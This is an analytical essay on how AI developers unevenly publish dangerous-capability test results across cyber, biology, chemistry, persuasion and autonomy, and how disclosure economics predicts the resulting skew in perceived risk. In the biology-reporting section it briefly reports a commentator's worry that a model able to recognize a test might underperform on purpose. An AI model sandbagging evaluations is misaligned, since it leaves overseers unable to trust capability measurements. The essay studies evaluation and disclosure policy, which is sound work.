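# Uneven Publication of AI Risk Tests and Its Effect on Views of AI Danger

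## What is tested, what is published, and why the rules differ

Companies that build large AI models, along with a few government institutes, test the models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a pathogen. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do in a given area. Testers often run them with the model's safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Developers publish some of the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Some results are hazardous to share, especially in certain areas, so developers have more reason to withhold results in those areas. People outside the companies may therefore misjudge which dangers are the greatest.

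*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, lists the abilities that need testing: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy. Nuclear weapons are a separate case because US law has classified information about them by default since 1946 (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*). That leaves five risk domains. A harmless test can illustrate each.

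- **Cyber.** The tester sets up a practice server with a deliberate weakness and hides a line of text on it. The model passes if it comes back with the text.
- **Biology.** In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had eight people carry out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude's help and some with only the internet. An experiment that compares people with and without a model is an uplift study. This one found no uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well.
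- **Chemistry.** The model explains why an ordinary reaction gave a poor yield, and the tester compares its answers with those of trained chemists.
- **Persuasion.** Volunteers give their opinion on, say, a sugar tax, talk it over with the model for ten minutes, and give their opinion again.
- **Autonomy.** This domain covers a model acting or improving AI without human direction, including automated AI research, self-replication and loss of control. In a simple test the model gets a slow piece of training code and a few hours to speed it up, and human engineers get the same job.

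Developers set thresholds in advance, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, and a test score leads to those safeguards only if the developer announces that the model has reached one. This verdict can be less definite than it sounds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. Reassuring verdicts are uncertain too, since Song and colleagues judged that the tests of 2025 could not yet rule out any given harmful ability.

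### Four layers of a report

The verdict of a risk test is separate from the score, method and test content that support it. Anthropic ran a trial with the Claude 4 models in which participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had basic internet access, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefense experts then graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The group with Claude did much better and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic published its verdict, these scores and an outline of the method. Its account leaves out the test content, which consists of the rubric items and the participants' plans.

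The line falls roughly where one would expect. A chart comparing two groups gives an attacker nothing useful, while a rubric that experts wrote to recognize a good plan is close to a checklist for making one. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, draws a similar line in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. So do Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, written for a biosecurity center at the research institute RAND. They score the probability and the impact of a project's misuse from one to five each, and let many high-risk projects go ahead if researchers limit what they publish about methods or data.

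With the line drawn there, an outsider who sees only the top two layers has to take them on trust, because a high score might come from a hard test or an easy one.

### Two kinds of hazard

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named the general problem. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Detailed data, such as a genetic sequence, can be dangerous, but Bostrom pointed out that an idea alone can be enough for a competent developer, and that demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to try it.

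An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to facts that are already public adds risk. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of options and doesn't know which would work best, so a public debate that singles out the worst ones narrows his search. Bostrom's example was a society that talks mostly about defending itself against viral attacks. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. Japan took the repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons were useful, and went on to build and use them. Al-Qaeda began its own program after noticing how much bioterrorism worried the United States.

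The upper layers are not always safe to publish, because a verdict can be an attention hazard even with every detail removed. By Anthropic's count, every safety framework that a frontier developer had published by July 2025 referred to biological risk. The company has also reported that Claude went within a year from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it on a test of virology troubleshooting, so anyone inclined to notice the risk already has. Withholding results can also draw attention. Bostrom warned that an adversary can learn from clumsy suppression that the secret is worth having.

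### Why software flaws get published

People who find security flaws in software have settled on a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then make the flaw public. The usual wait is 90 days, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*.

Anthropic, which uses Claude to look for flaws in other people's software, has worked to that deadline but will shorten it for flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets the new limit at 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. Flaws become public sooner if a patch is out. The target is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. Anthropic generally withholds full technical details for another 30 days after the patch so that users have time to install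 it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why this routine suits software and where it stops making sense. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the same thing anyway or lack the skill to use it. It most helps those who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Publication helps defenders only if a remedy exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Nearly all of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Attackers can often find a flaw themselves. A patch may take only weeks to write, it fixes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it worldwide.

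Models now find software flaws faster than people can check and repair them, and a disclosure norm that assumes a prompt patch looks weaker when the patch is late. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. That share will rise, because some of the reports were only days old. In the meantime, the company publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that the details match what Anthropic had on file.

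### Why biologists hesitate

Many pathogens have no equivalent of a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe mention HIV, which still has no vaccine. A biological method also can't be made secret again once it is public. Wasil and colleagues conclude that withholding a finding and releasing it shouldn't be weighed equally under deep uncertainty, because a researcher who withholds it can still release it later. The essay *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* even deliberately omits citations from a passage about hazards that are already public, on the grounds that every link makes the dangerous details a little easier to find.

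Biologists had argued about this for years. In 2001 an Australian team published work on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice, and critics feared that someone would try the same with smallpox. But the dispute that led to policy began in late 2011, over bird flu. The H5N1 virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered it so that it spread among ferrets, the animals researchers commonly use to model human influenza. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

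The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December 2011 all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals cut key parts. The board feared that methodological details would let someone with bad intentions repeat the experiments, according to NIH (2012), the US health research agency that had funded the work. The board had no legal power to enforce the recommendation. The journals agreed anyway, though *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the missing parts to the scientists who needed them.

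Nobody produced a workable plan. Board member Kenneth Berns told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that no agency was willing to run one. Twenty-two scientists and health officials called for full publication at the end of a meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012. At the end of March, the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The board explained in its official statement (NSABB, 2012) that the revised data did not seem to enable immediate misuse and that knowledge of specific mutations might improve the surveillance of flu outbreaks. NIH endorsed the reversal in April, while the Dutch government was still using export-control law to keep Fouchier from submitting his paper (CIDRAP News, *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*,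 2012).

So both papers in the case that made biologists cautious were eventually published. That caution led to rules about research that had not yet begun. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces these rules from the researchers' own year-long moratorium through a federal review policy in March 2012 and a funding pause in October 2014 to a new policy in 2024. Lewis and colleagues think the argument over publication itself remains largely unresolved.

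Withholding information can make a danger look worse than it is. In 2013 researchers described what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases. When other laboratories eventually obtained the bacteria, their findings contradicted both the claimed difference in sequence and the claim about antitoxins. Until then, few people had been able to check either claim.

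### Chemistry, persuasion and autonomy

As in biology, the most important consideration for publishing in chemistry is that a method cannot be withdrawn once it is published. The case for secrecy is somewhat weaker, though, because a chemical agent does not spread from one victim to the next, which lowers the stakes per incident, and much of the relevant knowledge has been in libraries for decades. Chemical results also tend to go missing because developers often group chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its early testing within this group concentrated on biology. A reader may therefore find a single verdict covering all four kinds of weapon, with very little about the other three.

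The results of persuasion tests seem easy to publish, but the methods call for more care. A conversation about a sugar tax endangers nobody, the result is a number of percentage points, and the main cost is recruiting volunteers. Shevlane and Dafoe, however, describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which no software update can fix. A published recipe for changing minds would pose the same problem, because many people could use it and the rest would have no easy defense. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does net harm to security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than in computer security. But they were considering papers, code and trained models, all of which reveal far more than a test score.

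Publishing is even less hazardous for autonomy tests, because the tasks are mostly ordinary engineering and developers themselves are best placed to act on a bad result. But there are other reasons not to publish. Developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or not, which invalidates the test. Results on automated AI research can also reveal how fast a company is moving. Song and colleagues add that a company may want to warn others about a dangerous ability it has found, but its techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

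### The hypothesis

Together, these differences suggest that publication could produce a skew, meaning a gap between how dangerous the domains are relative to one another and how dangerous an audience thinks they are. This would happen only if three things are true, and each could be false.

1. **Publication is uneven across the domains.** Hazards of the kind described above give developers a motive to publish unevenly, but they may not act on it. System cards might report the same things in the same detail everywhere, or differ more from company to company than from domain to domain.
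2. **The unevenness follows the hazard of publishing more than the danger itself.** The two are hard to pull apart in biology, where the possibility of uncontrolled spread makes an attack worse and also makes the methods riskier to print. If hazard and danger always went together, a gap in a report would be a fair warning sign, and a reader who knew the rule could correct for it. Commerce could also explain the gaps. When OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4, it cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". And a missing result may only mean that nobody ran the test.
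3. **Audiences judge danger by what they see.** Members of the public may never open a system card and may take their views from news or films. Experts may have private access, or may read silence as alarming. Even if published results do sway people, the direction is uncertain: a page of precise cyber scores could make that domain look the most threatening, or the best understood.

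## What theory predicts when only some results are published

Since around 1980, economists have studied the similar question of what a buyer should conclude when a seller knows how good his product is but doesn't say. Their basic result is that the seller gains nothing by keeping quiet, provided that a few conditions hold. If the same conditions held for AI risk tests, readers would correctly interpret every gap in a system card, and uneven publication would mislead nobody.

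### Why silence should not last

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, while buyers know only that it holds between 0 and 100. He may leave the box unlabeled or label it vaguely, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the label promises at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by printing the true number.

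Grossman deliberately chose a hard case and found that even a seller with no competitors, whose customers buy from him only once, can't mislead them.

The same reasoning applies to a risk test. Suppose that developers grade their models from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), that all five grades are equally likely, and that each developer wants readers to think its model is safe. If nobody published, readers would assume the average grade, 3, so developers with a 1 or a 2 would gain by publishing. Once they publish, the remaining grades are 3, 4 and 5, which average 4, so developers with a 3 gain by publishing too. That leaves 4 and 5, which average 4.5, so developers with a 4 also publish. Only developers with a 5 stay silent, and readers can infer their grade. Economists call this process unraveling.

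Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of his data but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, which means being able to check a statement like "I have reported everything I know." Few people outside an AI developer could check such a statement about its tests.

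Grossman concluded that if unraveling works, the law only needs to ban lying. This answered an argument people sometimes made, that the law has to force disclosure because firms hide facts that would cost almost nothing to reveal. The case for compulsory verdicts on AI models therefore depends on showing that unraveling fails.

The theory's prediction can fail when readers can't check what the developer publishes. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who can easily call himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify that, and explaining his actual contribution to the study of ulcers might take four years' worth of medical school. A developer that says only that its model is below a threshold is making a somewhat similar claim. In cybersecurity, it can support the claim by describing the test tasks. In biology, the details that would convince a skeptic are often dangerous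 to publish, so even a developer with a reassuring result may have trouble proving it.

Grossman proposed warranties for goods whose quality the seller can't prove. For example, a lawyer who can't prove his skill can agree to be paid only if he wins, and a client should be suspicious of a lawyer who refuses. Warranties work for lawsuits and used cars, but it is hard to see how one could cover a pandemic.

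### Costs, and doubt about whether a result exists

Unraveling also stops early if publishing costs something. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of accounting research, describes managers who want to keep their company's share price high and pay a cost for each disclosure. They reveal favorable information and withhold the rest, even though investors correctly presume that the withheld information is worse. Verrecchia finds the cost of giving away proprietary information the most compelling example.

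Suppose that models are graded from 1 to 5 for danger, and that publishing hurts a developer as much as looking 1.2 grades more dangerous would. A developer with a 1 still publishes, because the combined burden of 2.2 is lower than the average of 3 that readers would assume if it stayed silent. The remaining silent models then average 3.5, so a developer with a 2 publishes too, at a burden of 3.2. That raises the silent average to 4. A developer with a 3 would bear 4.2 by publishing, so it stays silent, and the process ends there. Readers who reason correctly are right on average about the silent models, but they can't tell which are 3s, 4s or 5s.

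Verrecchia notes that if the cost of disclosure fades over time, managers have a reason to delay bad news that they will eventually have to release. A patch removes most of the hazard of disclosing a software flaw, whereas a biological method stays hazardous. Theory would therefore predict late publication in cyber and permanent gaps in biology.

Managers also withhold information that would cost the company nothing to reveal. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why. His example was forecasts of annual earnings, which would move the share price without changing the earnings. One explanation, which Verrecchia traces to Dye's paper and later work, is that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. That doubt works like a cost of disclosure, because it makes silence weaker evidence of bad news.

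In an example with ten developers, five have not run a test that grades models from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and readers expect their models to average 3. The other five have run it, and their models got a 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the developers with a 4 and a 5 don't publish, the seven models without published grades average about 3.4. The developer with a 3 does better by publishing, and those with a 4 or 5 do better by staying silent. Readers therefore treat the model with a 5 as a 3.4. They also treat the untested models as a 3.4 rather than a 3, which slightly hurts the developers that never ran the test.

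An innocent explanation for a missing result is probably more believable in some domains than in others. Every frontier developer's safety framework covered biological risk by July 2025, so a reader can reasonably assume that a developer with no published biology result has at least tested for it. It is easier to believe that a developer with no published persuasion result never ran the test.

Selection is also a problem within long reports. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favorable ones. A buyer who understands this assumes the remaining data are no better than the worst item he has seen, so he isn't fooled, but he learns less than he could have. System cards contain far more results than most readers will absorb, and the choice of which results to show matters most in the executive summary.

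Rival developers or government institutes may not fill the gaps. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information burdens the sender, senders can respond to one another's openness by revealing less, and the audience can end up worse off with more senders. Openness by one sender can instead encourage it in others when the burden comes from concealing information. Biology looks more like the first case, so an institute and a developer might each reasonably leave a hazardous announcement to the other.

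### Readers who are too trusting

In all of the models so far, readers draw the right conclusion from silence, given what they know. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test whether people actually do this. A sender held private information and chose whether to provide it to a receiver, who then acted on what the sender had or hadn't provided. The experimenters also asked players what they believed about the other side.

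Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many were too optimistic about information they had not seen. Jin and colleagues found this insufficient skepticism when players didn't get repeated feedback.

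Suppose that readers assume every model without published results has a grade of 3.5 on the five-grade scale. Developers with grades 1 to 3 publish and those with a 4 or a 5 don't, so readers underestimate the unpublished grades by a full grade on average. Developers who know what readers assume have no reason to publish a 4 or a 5, because doing so would raise readers' estimate above 3.5.

How soon readers learn that they misjudged a missing AI test result depends on the type of risk. Someone who gives too little weight to a missing cyber result may find out within months, when attacks or patches appear, but the same mistake about a biology result may go uncorrected for decades, and the correction could be a catastrophe. Voters and legislators also lose no money when they misread a system card, whereas investors can lose money by misreading a disclosure. In Verrecchia's model of a perfectly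 competitive market, investors who give a disclosure the wrong weight do worse on average than those who weigh it correctly, and they are unlikely to survive in the market.

Receivers in the laboratory game had to judge a stranger's silence in an abstract setting, whereas people who read system cards for a living know the companies and may have learned to be suspicious. The experiment makes naive reading plausible, particularly among members of the public, who get little feedback, but it can't show how common naive reading is among experts.

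### When the motive is hazard

A developer may withhold a test result to avoid looking bad, or, if the result is an alarming one in biology, because publishing it could help someone build a weapon. Skeptical readers can push a developer worried about its image to publish, because silence no longer protects that image once they assume the worst. They put much less pressure on a developer worried about misuse, which may accept looking dangerous if publishing would spread harmful information.

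Publishing a test result also risks more harm when the model proves more dangerous. A finding that a model can't help with a biological weapon gives an attacker very little, while a detailed account of how it helped could give him a lot. Most disclosure models treat the cost of disclosure and the sender's private information as separate. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) instead considers a setting where a greater information advantage brings greater disclosure costs. The paper is about corporate managers, but of the economic models described here, its model best fits hazardous test results. One difference is that most of the harm from a leaked biological method falls on the public, so it restrains a developer only if the developer cares about the public or fears the blame.

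Statisticians would call the resulting data "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. The standard example is a survey in which people with high incomes are more likely to skip the question about income. The average answer is then too low, and surveying ten times as many people doesn't help, because people with high incomes still skip the question more often. Reading more system cards doesn't help either if the same results are missing from all of them. The reader needs to know something about why results are missing, such as how often developers withhold alarming ones.

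Developers that withhold results because they are hazardous should publish somewhat differently from those that withhold them out of embarrassment. The hazard is mostly in the test content, so a cautious developer can usually publish its verdict and scores and say openly that it has left something out. An embarrassed developer would rather omit the verdict or make it vague, without drawing attention to the omission. The distinction isn't perfect, because a verdict can itself be an attention hazard, and Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression gives even a cautious developer some reason not to disclose that it is withholding something.

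### Two equally dangerous domains

To quantify the skew, suppose that each model has a 0.5 probability of being highly dangerous in cyber and the same probability in biology. Tests always detect the danger when it exists. Developers publish reassuring results with probability 0.9 in both domains, but they publish alarming results with probability 0.9 in cyber and only 0.3 in biology. The expected numbers for every 100 models are as follows.

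| Domain | Alarming result, published | Reassuring result, published | Silent and dangerous | Silent and not dangerous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cyber | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Biology | 15 | 45 | 35 | 5 |

Readers therefore see an alarming cyber report for 45% of models and an alarming biology report for 15%, a threefold gap even though the two domains are equally dangerous. News coverage could widen the gap if reporters ignore the reassuring results.

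How much a missing result should change a reader's estimate of danger depends on how much more often developers withhold alarming results than reassuring ones. In biology, developers withhold 70% of alarming results and 10% of reassuring ones, so a dangerous model is seven times as likely as a safe one to have no published result. A missing result therefore raises the odds of danger from even to seven to one, a probability of 0.875. This matches the table, where 35 of the 40 biology models without published results are dangerous. In cyber, developers withhold both kinds of result equally often, so a missing result leaves the probability at 0.5.

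A reader who ignores missing results would put the probability that a biology model with no published result is dangerous at 0.5, when it should be 0.875. A reader who generalizes from the published results alone would underestimate the danger in biology. Of the 60 published biology results, 15 are alarming, so this reader would conclude that a quarter of models are dangerous in biology, when the true share is half, the same as this reader would infer for cyber.

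A reader who reasons correctly about missing results can still estimate the danger of the domain as a whole. He counts the 15 models with published alarms as dangerous and the 45 with reassuring results as safe, and he gives each of the 40 models with no published result a 0.875 probability of being dangerous. His expected total is 50 dangerous models out of 100, which is correct. He may be wrong about a particular unreported model, but uneven publication doesn't bias his view of biology relative to cyber.

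Readers can also be too suspicious of missing results. If there are another 100 models that nobody has tested for biology, and half of them are dangerous, then 140 models have no published biology result and 85 of those are dangerous. The probability that a model without a published result is dangerous therefore falls to about 0.61. A reader who assumes that developers tested every model still uses 0.875, and concludes that about 69% of models are dangerous in biology when the true figure is 50%. Uneven publication now makes biology look worse than cyber.

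So the same missing results can make biology look less dangerous than cyber, equally dangerous, or more dangerous, depending on who is reading. We can't tell which of these impressions readers will form just by counting the missing results.

The example is also sensitive to its assumptions. If only one model in ten were dangerous in biology, silence would raise the probability of danger to about 0.44, which is a large increase but no longer close to certainty. If developers published only 30% of all biology results, reassuring or not, readers would see the same 15 alarms but could infer nothing from silence. However, that rule would withhold many harmless results. Errors in real tests would weaken every inference in the example.

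### Other motives that leave the same gaps

The pattern in the table could arise even if developers weren't worried about hazards. They might publish alarming cyber results at a high rate because they want publicity. A model that finds serious software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands but also worth paying for, so a developer can present one result as both a warning and an advertisement. Such a developer has the same reason to publish a high cyber score that a seller has to disclose a full box of apples. Very few legitimate customers want help with pathogens, so the developer gains much less from publishing an alarming biology result.

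The low rate in biology has commercial explanations too. An alarming result could frighten customers, attract regulators or oblige the developer to pay for stronger safeguards. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation could withhold 70% of its alarming biology results and 10% of its reassuring ones, and its row of the table would be the same as that of a company trying to prevent an attack. In autonomy, a developer that wants to hide its rate of progress from competitors might withhold alarming and reassuring results alike. In either field, skipping a test is an easier way to avoid publishing alarming results than running it and withholding them.

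Some developers might even hold back good news. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, consider senders whose audience already has some information about them. Among senders with good news, the worst have the most to gain from announcing it, so an announcement can make the sender look bad. Their evidence comes from university teachers' use of titles such as "Dr" and "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A well-regarded developer could similarly choose not to announce that it had passed an easy safety test. If this were common, more of the models with unpublished results would be safe, and readers should find missing results less alarming. Harbaugh and To suggest that it could help to have a third party release the news or to require the sender to release it.

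Weak cyber results offer one way to tell whether a developer withholds results because they are hazardous or to gain publicity. A developer concerned only with hazard has no reason to hide a model's failure to break into a practice server, but one seeking publicity does. Suppose the publicity-seeking developer still publishes 90% of its alarming cyber results but only half of its reassuring ones. Readers would see the same 45 alarming results per 100 models, but these would now make up nearly two-thirds of the published cyber results. Only five of the 30 models without published results would be dangerous, so a missing cyber result would suggest that a model is not dangerous.

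## Developers' reports on cyber, biology and chemistry

System cards from the autumn of 2026 look different from the example above, which supposed that developers publish most of their alarming cyber results and withhold most of their alarming biology results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, has a biology section of about 16 pages. Of the three domains, only chemistry has almost no material of its own.

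OpenAI rates dangerous abilities on two levels, High and the more serious Critical. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's ratings of both models as Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry, which share one rating. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known kinds and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It decided that its November model, which comes in two versions, Fable and Mythos, had not reached CB-2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

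Outside testers have also published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers biology, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cyber. The table shows what the two companies and their outside testers published in 2026 on six reporting items.

| Reporting item | Cyber | Biology | Chemistry |
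|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 | Virology Capabilities Test, Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and others | Nothing separate from biology |
| Score | GPT-6 Astra: 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test | Nothing separate |
| Human baseline | Comparisons are mostly with earlier models | Experts: 21.6% on the same virology test | Nothing separate |
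| Result that would have changed the verdict | OpenAI describes the Critical level in words | Unclear for CB-2; not yet chosen for one OpenAI test | Same verdict as biology |
| Outside tester | AISI | SecureBio, Center for AI Safety, Sequitur Research | Nothing separate |
| Statement of what is withheld | Unpatched flaws go to the software's maintainers first | OpenAI withholds two experts' findings and gives a reason | Nothing separate |

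The cyber scores are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Two of the four cyber tests come from Anthropic's card for its September models. The chemistry column is based largely on the headings in OpenAI's cards, so a few chemistry questions may be in tests with biological names.

Biology reporting compares well with cyber reporting in most rows, and its human baseline is better. On one biology test, a model scored 61% where experts scored 21.6%, so readers can judge roughly how impressive the result is. When a model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a cyber test, readers could tell only that it beat the previous model.

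### What the biology pages contain

OpenAI groups its biology tests by threshold, with one set for High, another for Critical and a third that it calls informational. Mowshowitz found that scores had fallen slightly on the High tests and shown a small net gain on the Critical tests. He tentatively doubted that the models belonged at Critical in biology, and he worried that a model able to recognize a test might underperform on purpose.

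Several of the tests discussed in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* were new to its author, Turner (2026). For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. It gave the model the background and hypothesis for each experiment and asked how likely the result was to support the hypothesis. The test is appealing because the model is unlikely to have read the answers in training. But 21 results is a small sample, which readers can criticize because OpenAI published the number.

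EUREKA-Bench tests the model's ability to devise new prediction methods in computational biology, and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI included it because scientific creativity could lead to harm in ways that are hard to anticipate. In a third test, Sequitur Research measured how much of a multi-week laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out in simulation without help. The project used harmless organisms. The simulated laboratory was well equipped, so the result doesn't directly show what someone could do in a garage.

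Anthropic relied partly on a trial with people. Participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored the reports they submitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results:

- No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.
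- Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

Anthropic also described the model's weaknesses. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant, and it overestimated how novel a small variation on existing work was.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because several are estimates by people who had just used the model or graded its output. Anthropic's 2025 trial, by contrast, had a comparison group without Claude. The new numbers are also mixed, since feasibility was still low but the estimated time needed to do the work without the model had nearly doubled.

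### The result that would have changed the verdict

A reader can't tell which of those two numbers mattered more to Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but said Anthropic should make clear what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. In his account, the company gathers a lot of data, the numbers go up, and then someone decides whether they have gone up enough. He called marginal decisions of this kind "a function of vibes", though he thought most of them were good. He worried that a sudden jump in ability might not show up in advance.

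Anthropic may have no triggering score to publish, or it may be keeping one secret, perhaps to stop people from aiming just below it. OpenAI admitted in its card that it did not yet have even an indicative threshold for concerning results on the simulated laboratory test. The word "yet" suggests that it wants one. If a company hasn't chosen a threshold, it has to do more work on the test before it can disclose one.

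McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues tried to address this in August 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Under the standard, developers should report how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability, and how the model's score compares with a baseline. They should also explain how the results led to their verdict, including what evidence would have led to a different one.

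By that standard, reporting on biology in late 2026 is strong on scores and baselines but weak on explaining how results lead to a decision about risk. Outsiders can learn which version of GPT-6.2 Astra was used in which virology test, whether its safeguards were on, and how experts did. But they can't tell from the Mythos 5.2 results what would have persuaded Anthropic to declare CB-2.

STREAM also began with benchmarks, meaning tests with fixed questions and a score. Much of the new evidence in the November cards comes from expert trials and exploratory exercises, which are harder to fit into a template. A developer could fill in every part of the template for its virology benchmark without telling readers enough about the trial that decided the verdict.

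### What OpenAI withheld, and why

OpenAI disclosed that it had withheld one set of findings. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive, non-public information about biological threats out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. The experts worked in a secure environment, and nobody shared details outside the testing group. In a passage that Turner quotes, OpenAI explained that publishing specific findings could itself be a safety risk "by drawing attention to harmful biological insights". OpenAI's reason for leaving the findings out of its system card is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

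OpenAI did publish the experts' overall verdict. The experts found the model weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

This matches the previous section's prediction for a developer worried about hazard. But because the verdict was reassuring, a developer that cared only about its image would probably have published it too. The two motives would lead to different choices only if experts in such an exercise found something alarming. If the next card then left out the exercise's verdict, that would suggest the developer was protecting its image.

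Threat models, which describe who might do what with a model's help, are a less clear case. The safeguards chapter of the GPT-6.2 card has a section on threat modeling for biology and chemistry, so OpenAI doesn't treat the whole subject as secret. A general account of likely attackers and the help they would need is much safer to publish than a detailed attack plan.

### SecureBio's assessment

An outside group can publish findings about a model that its developer would rather leave out. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the model's release. On December 2 it posted a public summary that linked to a technical report with all of its benchmark results. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the methods.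 SecureBio also checked its own work against AEF-1, a transparency standard for independent assessments.

The main result was GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's. It scored about the same on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts. It improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but did worse than its predecessor on two other tests, one of molecular biology and one of highly specialized knowledge. The version without safeguards also reproduced published biological AI tools from the papers that described them, and some of its copies outperformed the originals. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed and did not amount to a distinct step up in biological ability.

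SecureBio left refused questions out of these scores, so they measure how well the model does when it answers. A member of the public who asked the same questions would encounter safeguards. Readers can easily miss this difference when a newspaper prints a single percentage.

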